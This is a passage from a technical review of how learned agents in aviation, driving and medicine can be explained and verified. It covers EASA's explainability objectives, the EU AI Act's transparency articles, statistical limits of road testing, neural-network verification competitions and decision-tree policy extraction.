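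The concept paper also requires a company that reuses an approved model to revisit its explanation methods if it installs the model elsewhere, gives it a new task or changes the development tools. If the company only moves the model to different computing hardware, it must repeat the confidence and monitoring objectives but not EXP-03. Skipping EXP-03 is reasonable for an exact copy, but companies often compress networks to fit small onboard computers, and a compressed network can give the same answers on the test data for different reasons. EASA has separate objectives for checking such conversions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one that requires the company to show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour, which is a test of outputs.

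### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The ten operational objectives start from the task because pictures of a network's filters are no use to a pilot. The need for these objectives depends on how much authority the system has, and EASA sorts systems into levels on that basis.

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the user during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives, such as an enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
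| 1B | Helps the user choose, such as the diversion assistant | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A, 2B | Selects and carries out some actions under the user's full oversight | Enough to cooperate with the system or, at 2B, to negotiate a shared plan |
| 3A | Acts by itself, while a person can override it when needed | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None, because nobody is there to receive it |

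The need for operational explanation rises with the system's authority, then disappears at the highest level. EASA still expects explanations for developers and certifiers at every level from 1 to 3, and adjusts this requirement mainly to the harm that a failure could do. This seems right, because removing the pilot also removes the person most likely to notice a bad recommendation, which makes what certifiers learn beforehand more important.

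For each output that matters to the task, the company decides what explanation the user needs (EXP-10), presents it clearly (EXP-11) and makes it relevant (EXP-12). An explanation is relevant if the user can use it to judge whether the action is appropriate. EASA suggests what it might contain, including the goal of the action, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data. If the diversion assistant recommends a distant airport and shows that its weather report for the nearer one is three hours old, the pilot can request a new report without understanding the network. Explanations like this are probably the most useful in a cockpit, because the user can check them against other information.

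EXP-13 and EXP-14 deal with the level of detail. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and anyone in an emergency needs less. EASA also ties the level of detail to trust, because a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while one who doubts it may want more before accepting the decision. This is a questionable guide for a safety rule, since a pilot who trusts the assistant too much would get the least information to help catch its mistakes. A later EASA paper (2026), written for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists over-trust among the problems that AI brings.

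EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover timing. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would give it afterwards or on request. It also counts training as a form of explanation, since a pilot who has learned how the assistant usually works can interpret a recommendation without an on-screen message. The last two objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, cover procedures for responding to the monitoring signals and warnings about unsafe operating conditions, so the explainability requirements again include alarms.

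EXP-17 requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. It comes closer than any other operational objective to requiring faithfulness. EASA describes how a company might meet the requirements for clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but gives no such guidance for validity. A company could therefore write a well-designed, well-timed message such as "nearer airport rejected, crosswind" without having an agreed test of whether the crosswind affected the ranking. An assessor could still check this by varying the crosswind in recorded cases.

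### The proposed rules and reinforcement learning

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says it should first cover the parts of aviation that the Act names and allow an extension to others later. A second notice is to connect the general specifications to existing aviation law. The terms of reference for the work list rules on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain by September 2026.

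The proposal keeps the cautious limits of Issue 02. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it would at first restrict how critical an AI system may be and would not permit learning during operation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, developers must train offline and introduce updates through documented changes, and organisations must keep traceable records for oversight and investigation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone blog 120magl, reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It lists the duty to provide operational explanations under human-centred design, in specification DS.AI.170, along with shared situational awareness and error handling.

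The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Understanding and tracking are very different standards, and a regulator could meet the demand for tracking with recordings alone.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is the last issue planned under the agency's current AI roadmap. It adds symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge), Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 had put off. This is therefore the first version of the guidance to cover agents trained by trial and error.

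*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned guide to the opening chapters, describes how Issue 03 would handle systems that act without a person at the controls. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. The guide also reports that EASA keeps its division between operational and developers' explanations, and that it treats the operational design domain as a proxy for traceability. An assessor who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least confirm that it occurred within the declared conditions. This check is useful but limited, since the car that braked for a reflection was well inside its domain. Delegated oversight also changes the audience for explanations, because a machine overseer can use a confidence value or a warning about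 inputs but not a sentence written for a pilot.

Several of the Issue 02 objectives are hard to apply to reinforcement learning, and any version for agents has to address these difficulties. Monitoring is the clearest case, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. Changing the agent's policy changes how much time it spends in each state, even when the world stays the same. Suppose an agent learns to space landing aircraft more tightly than human controllers do. A monitor built on data from human controllers would flag the traffic the agent had created as unusual. Developers could build the monitor on the agent's own simulated traffic instead, but they would have to rebuild it after every retraining, and it would be only as good as the simulator.

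Confidence is also harder to define for an agent than for a classifier, whose answers have a correct label, at least in principle. If an agent's policy gives $\pi(a \mid s) = 0.98$, then 0.98 is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, not the probability that the action is safe. The agent may also estimate the total reward to expect from the action, but even a precise estimate does not account for a hazard that the reward function leaves out.

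The division between explaining a whole model and explaining one output also leaves out sequences of actions. An agent may do something that looks odd by itself because of what it will do next, such as slowing one aircraft to make room for another three minutes later. An investigator would need an explanation of the sequence. Saulières treats sequences as a separate target of explanation, but Issue 02 does not.

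Few companies will face these problems at Level 3 soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050. But a reinforcement-learning agent could come into use much earlier at Level 1, recommending actions for a pilot or controller to carry out.

### The EU AI Act

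The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles, often cited together as transparency rules, impose different duties.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and follow how the system performs in use.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring explanation. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the system has no such ability, the qualification "where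 applicable" may leave the provider with nothing to describe. The provider must still make the output interpretable, but a deployer can interpret "brake" or "divert to the second airport" without knowing what produced it.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. They need general knowledge of the system more than an explanation of each action. EASA similarly warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

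Only Article 86 gives an individual a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and that person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) lists Article 86 among the legal sources of explainability, alongside EU and UK data-protection law.

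The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 86 therefore gives no right to an explanation to a resident whose power fails because a learned agent mispredicted the load on the grid, or to a driver injured where an agent controlled the traffic lights.

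The motorcyclist behind the braking car would not have a right to an explanation either. Driving systems are not in Annex III, and the car's braking was not a decision that an organisation took about him on the basis of an AI output. If the insurer then used software to reject his claim, data-protection law might entitle him to an explanation of that rejection, but not of the braking. The right works well enough for a refused loan but hardly applies to agents that act physically. It is therefore mostly a mistake to cite the Act as proof that the law already requires safety-critical agents to explain their actions.

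Cars and aircraft are also largely outside the Act's direct scope, because lawmakers left them to sector law. The Act amends that law so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 do it for road vehicles. The requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15, include logging, transparency and oversight, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. "Take into account" leaves regulators considerable freedom, and NPA 2025-07 describes how EASA proposes to use it.

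A 2026 amending regulation postponed the Act's main duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. These requirements will not directly bind cars or aircraft on either date, and their manufacturers have to wait for the sector rules.

### Road vehicles, the FAA and medical devices

For road vehicles, the duty to explain concerns the manufacturer's design more than the network. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to explain the system's functions, control strategies and safety concept to the approval authority. The driver must be able to see whether the system is active and when to take over. A manufacturer can meet these duties by describing what the car should do near pedestrians and what happens when a sensor fails. In 2026 the UN forum for vehicle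 regulations took up a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case, tests, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and reporting once vehicles are on the road.

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard, leaves more room for explanation. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The standard would call the shop sign's reflection a triggering condition, meaning a feature of the scene that sets off hazardous behaviour. Engineers must search for such conditions, and interpretability analysis can help. A saliency map with a bright patch on the road surface, for example, would give them a reason to test reflections. But they could also find the problem by driving past many shop signs, and they must ultimately show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

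The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications, whereas EASA started from general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. One of its principles is to avoid treating AI as a person, so that accountability stays with designers and developers. In their summary, companies will have to show that the system's decisions are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. A system could meet the second condition if a pilot can oversee it, even if she can't explain it. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes once in service, from learning AI, which does, and will limit its first approvals to learned AI.

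The clearest example of the FAA's approach is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins, in which a compact neural network suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where an error would do little harm. Its submission described the network's design and intended conditions, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an explanation of the network's individual suggestions was not among the main items submitted. This mattered very little, because engineers who already have an algorithm for the same task can compare the two on as many flights as they like. A city-driving agent has no such reference, so the case is a weak precedent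 for approving one on the same evidence.

(Britain is closer to the European approach. The UK CAA, its aviation regulator, sets out EASA's framework, including explainability, in a special condition for machine-learning systems.)

US medical law uses explanation to help decide which software needs approval as a medical device. Some software that gives recommendations to clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This gives developers a commercial reason to explain their software's recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover an agent that acts directly on a patient, such as one that controls an insulin pump, because no clinician reviews its individual decisions. For machine-learning devices that do need approval, the Food and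 Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles in 2024. These are guidance, and they call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, but about its logic only when that information is available.

The table shows who must receive what under each of these texts. Only some of the entries are explanations of why a system acts as it does.

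| Who | What they must be told | When | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and certifiers of aviation systems | How inputs relate to outputs; remaining bias; evidence against unintended behaviour | Before approval, and again after most changes | EASA, EXP-01 to EXP-03; guidance |
| Airlines and manufacturers | When inputs, outputs or confidence leave their limits | Throughout operation | EASA, EXP-04 to EXP-08; guidance |
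| Pilots and controllers | Enough to judge whether an action is appropriate; warnings of unsafe conditions | In training, then before, during or after the action, depending on urgency | EASA, EXP-10 to EXP-19; guidance, with rules proposed |
| Aviation accident investigators | What the system received and did, and how it interacted with its user | After an accident or incident | EASA, EXP-09; guidance |
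| Organisations that use high-risk AI | How to interpret the output; accuracy, limits and known risks | Before use, in the instructions | AI Act, Article 13; law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| People who oversee high-risk AI | Its capacities and limits, and how to override or stop it | Before and during use | AI Act, Article 14; law, same dates |
| People affected by certain AI-based decisions | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request | AI Act, Article 86; law, excludes critical infrastructure |
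| Vehicle approval authorities | The system's functions, control strategies and safety concept | Before type approval | UN Regulation No. 157; binding where countries apply it |
| The FAA | The network's design, intended conditions, training and test results | Before approval, agreed case by case | Collins altitude adviser; a precedent for similar systems |
| US clinicians | The basis for each recommendation | When they use the software | Condition for exemption from device law |

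## Can a learned agent be verified before deployment without being explained?

The FAA's handling of the Collins altitude adviser suggests that a regulator will sometimes accept evidence of what a learned system does without an explanation of why. Where a wrong action can kill, that evidence has to be very strong. Developers can seek it without understanding the policy, either by running the agent until they know its failure rate well enough or by trying to prove mathematically that certain failures never happen.

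### How much testing is enough

Suppose every hour of operation carries the same small probability $p$ of a failure, independently of the other hours. The chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high $p$ could be before such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

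The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

Aircraft designers usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by flying would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of how the parts are connected. For software, they rely on the tracing and review that training undermines.

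Road deaths are more frequent, so the distances needed are shorter, though still long. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

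Showing that the cars are better takes far more driving. If they really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

When they wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, has now driven 271 million with nobody at the wheel. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the company calculates its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's percentage reduction. Together,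 the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected of human drivers.

With 185 crashes, the margin of error on the rate is about ±14%, too small for the gap to be due to chance. The human benchmark is less certain, because it depends on which drivers and roads Waymo chose for comparison. But an independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

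This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would only just bring the upper bound on the cars' death rate down to the human rate. The evidence also came from running a taxi service, so nobody had it when deciding whether to allow the first driverless cars.

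The arithmetic also assumes that the system and its use do not change, as Lorenzo Strigini points out on a mailing list for safety engineers (Jones (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). But driving software changes often. Suppose an operator covers 270 million miles with nine successive software versions, 30 million miles each. Even if nobody has died, the newest version's own miles show only that it causes fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about nine times the human rate.

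The miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence that the new one is safe. A company that has produced eight safe versions is probably good at building and testing them, and the ninth probably behaves much like the eighth. But the mileage doesn't establish that the two behave alike, and retraining a policy to fix one fault may change what it does in other situations. Moving the cars to a snowy city would also make the earlier miles weaker evidence, even if the software stayed the same.

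Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as one supplement to road testing. A simulator can cover billions of miles, but the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for simulated streets, and someone still has to show that real streets are similar enough.

### From a property to a proof

Formal verification covers every situation in a stated range instead of a sample. An engineer states a property of the network $f$, such as "for every input $x$ in the set $X$, the output $f(x)$ lies in the acceptable set $Y$". The verifier, a separate program, negates the property and searches for a counterexample:

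$$\text{Is there an } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \notin Y?$$

If the search finds an input in $X$ that violates the property, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property is proved.

Since $X$ usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, the verifier has to use the structure of the network. Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the rest of such a network is linear, so standard linear programming can handle it. Each ReLU is also linear when the sign of its input is fixed, but that sign may change over a wide range of network inputs, which makes verification difficult.

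Consider a tiny network whose input $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and whose output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2x-1) + \text{ReLU}(1-x).$$

Suppose safety requires $y \le 1.5$. The verifier searches for an $x$ with $y > 1.5$, first by propagating bounds. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $2x-1$ runs from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second has the same range. Adding the two upper limits gives $y \le 2$, which is not enough to prove $y \le 1.5$.

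This bound is too pessimistic because the first term reaches 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = 0$. The verifier therefore splits the range at $x = 0.5$, where the first ReLU switches on, and repeats the calculation for each half.

| Range of $x$ | $\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
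| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

Neither half can contain a counterexample, so the property holds for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The true maximum is only 1, since $y$ equals $1-x$ in the left half and $x$ in the right half. A verifier that carries such formulas through the network instead of plain ranges gets tighter bounds and needs fewer splits. If the requirement had been $y \le 0.9$, the search could have returned the counterexample $x = 0.95$, where $y$ is also 0.95.

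### ACAS Xu and the tools since

The best-known early success was *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The verifier extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on it, the verifier temporarily allows a ReLU's recorded input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

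The ACAS Xu prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), five inputs give the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and the lowest of five outputs determines the turn advisory. One of the ten properties requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 cases. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

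In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the statements checked were false. The problem is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example in commercial software.

α,β-CROWN, the tool in that example, won the competition in 2025 and again in 2026, when Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools. It combines bound propagation on graphics processors with case splitting, the approach on which the leading tools have largely converged. Its 2025 results show that the number of weights is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle.

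| Network | Parameters | Question | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice obey a rule throughout a range of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255? | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Does the label survive small changes to the image? | 129 of 200 |
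| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them? | 18 of 18 |

The organisers of the transformer test removed the easy cases, so its score understates what the tool can do. But the questions about images are much narrower than those about ACAS Xu. Each one covers only images very close to a single picture, and a proof for one picture does not apply to any other. The two transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, which a robustness proof would not show.

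A certifier also has to ask whether the verifier itself is correct. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark in which every property was false and the counterexamples were deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, NNV, which includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, reported 190 of 200 properties as proved. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of the verdicts conflict. The organisers hope to require tools to output proofs, which a simpler program could then check. Until then, "verified" means that a complicated program found no counterexample, and a second tool should repeat any check on which lives depend.

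Rounding causes a less obvious problem, because verifiers often reason about exact real numbers while computers round at every step. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts as refuting another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes verdicts reproducible but does not settle which verdict is right very close to the limit. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than she needs, for example $y \le 1.5$ where the limit is 1.6.

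### Controllers whose actions change their inputs

All these checks treat the network in isolation. An agent's output changes what it receives next, so an engineer who wants to prove that a car keeps its distance for five seconds must verify the network and the car's motion together. She starts with a set of possible states, computes bounds on the network's outputs for that set, and uses equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the car could reach by the next control step. She repeats this for each step. The bounds are slightly too wide each time, and the excess builds up, so the computed set may eventually include crashes that could never happen.

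A separate competition covers this problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead, about 80 to 100 metres away, starts to brake gently, and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

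The collision-avoidance benchmark had mixed results. Nine small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards it. The property to be verified is that the two stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the property holds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it holds only at 19.5.

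The networks could not have prevented the failures at 28.5 feet per second. By the benchmark's equations, even the hardest permitted pull-up, started immediately, leaves the aircraft less than 98 feet apart after two seconds. The property also ignores horizontal distance, although the two aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the ten seconds end. The counterexample is correct, but it shows a problem with the starting conditions and the requirement. An engineer has to work out why the property failed before she can know what to fix.

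Spacecraft docking remains an unsolved verification problem. The controller, a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons trained by reinforcement learning, must keep the craft's speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. It seems to do so in simulation, but proving it is difficult, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also very small, since the fastest permitted start is about 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is about 0.403, so even slightly loose bounds would make the proof fail. One tool, JuliaReach, verified the controller after halving the range of starting speeds.

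None of the 12 benchmarks has a controller with more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, and the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025. A camera-based driving policy has far more neurons and inputs.

### Hardness, models and missing specifications

Verification is difficult partly because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Sasaki and colleagues note. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of "on" and "off", far too many to check one by one. Good bounds on the neurons' inputs usually show that most neurons are always on or always off, so the verifier needn't check both cases for those neurons. This is why ACAS Xu networks can be verified in seconds.

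How hard a particular network is to verify depends partly on its training. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds for one of the same size whose developers had trained it on sets of states instead of single points. Developers who plan for verification from the start can therefore do much better than the worst case suggests. (They can also verify something simpler than the network, such as an extracted decision tree or a shield.)

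Faster tools wouldn't fix a wrong model of the world. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead brakes gently and that the equations of motion are exactly right. If the car brakes hard on ice, the proof no longer applies. Even a small modelling choice can reverse the result. In a benchmark where a controller has to steady a pendulum, three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets its target. The fourth, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found that the controller fails. An engineer has to measure the real hardware to find out which assumption matches it.

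The hardest problem for driving is that nobody can formally specify some of the most important properties. Proving that a car sees every pedestrian requires defining $X$, the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian, as a condition on pixels. Engineers train a network because they can't write that condition. Cheaper computation doesn't solve this problem. AI made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce in 2026, but somebody must still specify what to prove.

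Researchers therefore verify substitutes. Kaulen and colleagues include a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, for 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to be proved is that after any small change to a given image, at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object with enough confidence. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 61 of 72 cases. This matters because a detector that loses a pedestrian when a few pixels change is dangerous. But each proof covers only small changes to one image in which somebody has already identified the object. It doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different pose or one partly hidden behind a van.

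Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that draws images from a few numbers. In one of the 2025 benchmarks, these numbers are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. The engineer can then state a much more meaningful property, such as "the estimated distance is close to the true one". Three tools settled all 21 cases. However, a proof covers only images that the second network can draw. If it never draws reflections on wet asphalt, for example, the engineer has to show in some other way that the drawn images represent the real ones.

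### When a proof is enough

A proof covers every input in its range but gives no reason for any single output. In the worked example, the proof that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 doesn't explain why $y$ is 0.7 when $x$ is 0.3. Likewise, a proof that ACAS Xu never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on doesn't explain why it advised a pilot to turn sharply left instead of gently. A certifier can still learn from that proof one thing the system won't do in head-on approaches, including those nobody has tried.

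Proving that an agent has a property over a range of situations can be enough for approval if the property captures the hazard and the range includes every situation the agent will meet. Suppose a learned controller sets the dose of an insulin pump, and engineers prove that it never delivers more than a fixed amount in an hour. If the pump delivers what the controller commands, a certifier can rule out doses above that limit without knowing the reason for each dose. She still needs other evidence that the controller doesn't give too little insulin, or a dose that is within the limit but too high for a patient who has just exercised. Cruise control and collision avoidance between two aircraft are also fairly good candidates for this kind of proof because they involve few variables.

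After an accident, a proof can narrow the inquiry. Suppose engineers have proved that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain dangerous instruction for inputs in its approved range, but the log shows that it gave one. Then the inputs were outside that range, the running network differed from the verified one, or the proof was wrong, and an investigator can check each possibility. If the harmful action didn't violate any property the engineers proved, the proof can't help her find its cause.

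The car that braked for a shop sign's reflection is in this position. Its manufacturer would like to prove that it never brakes hard without good reason, but nobody can define "good reason" in terms of camera images. Engineers can state a narrower property only after editing the recording and discovering that the car was responding to the reflection. The property is that, in a given wet-street scene, changing the brightness of a marked patch of road within set limits must not turn light braking into hard braking. If the network is small enough, a verifier could check this for every brightness in the range, whereas the edited recording tested only one.

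## Which explanations can be proved to match what the agent may do?

A proof that an agent never breaks a rule does not explain its individual actions, and most explanation methods give reasons without proving that they are the real ones. An engineer can get both a proof and an explanation if what she inspects also chooses or limits the agent's actions. She can replace the network with a readable decision tree, or keep the network and put a readable shield between it and the controls. She can also leave the system unchanged and use a verifier to prove which inputs were enough to guarantee a particular action.

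### From a network to a decision tree

Neural networks usually learn control tasks more easily than decision trees do, so researchers often train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. This is called policy extraction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the best-known method, VIPER, which uses the network as a teacher:

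1. Run the network on the task and record each state it meets, together with its action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Run the tree on the task. It makes mistakes and so reaches states that the network never met. Record what the network would have done in each of them.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

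A tree that copies the network almost everywhere can still perform terribly. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy differs from the teacher in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs from it almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the network acts from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the agent takes action $a$ first and the network then takes over. The weight is what the worst possible action would cost. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the records in proportion to their weights.

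Suppose a driving network predicts a score of 500 points on an empty road, or 495 if it takes the worst action. Near a pedestrian it predicts 480, or −520 with the worst action. The weights are the differences, 5 and 1,000, so the tree is trained on the second state 200 times as often as the first and is much more likely to get it right.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. For cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, three nodes were enough. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% lower than the network.

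The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, but in a car, another network would have to derive such numbers from the camera images. The tree could then explain why the car brakes for a pedestrian detected five metres ahead, but not why the camera network detected one.

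### What a proof about a tree covers

Each leaf of one of these trees covers a box-shaped region of states in which the action is always the same, which makes the tree easy to check. To find out how far the Pong inputs could shift before the action changed, Bastani and colleagues needed under three seconds per state. For a network with the same seven inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. (Network verifiers have become much faster since.)

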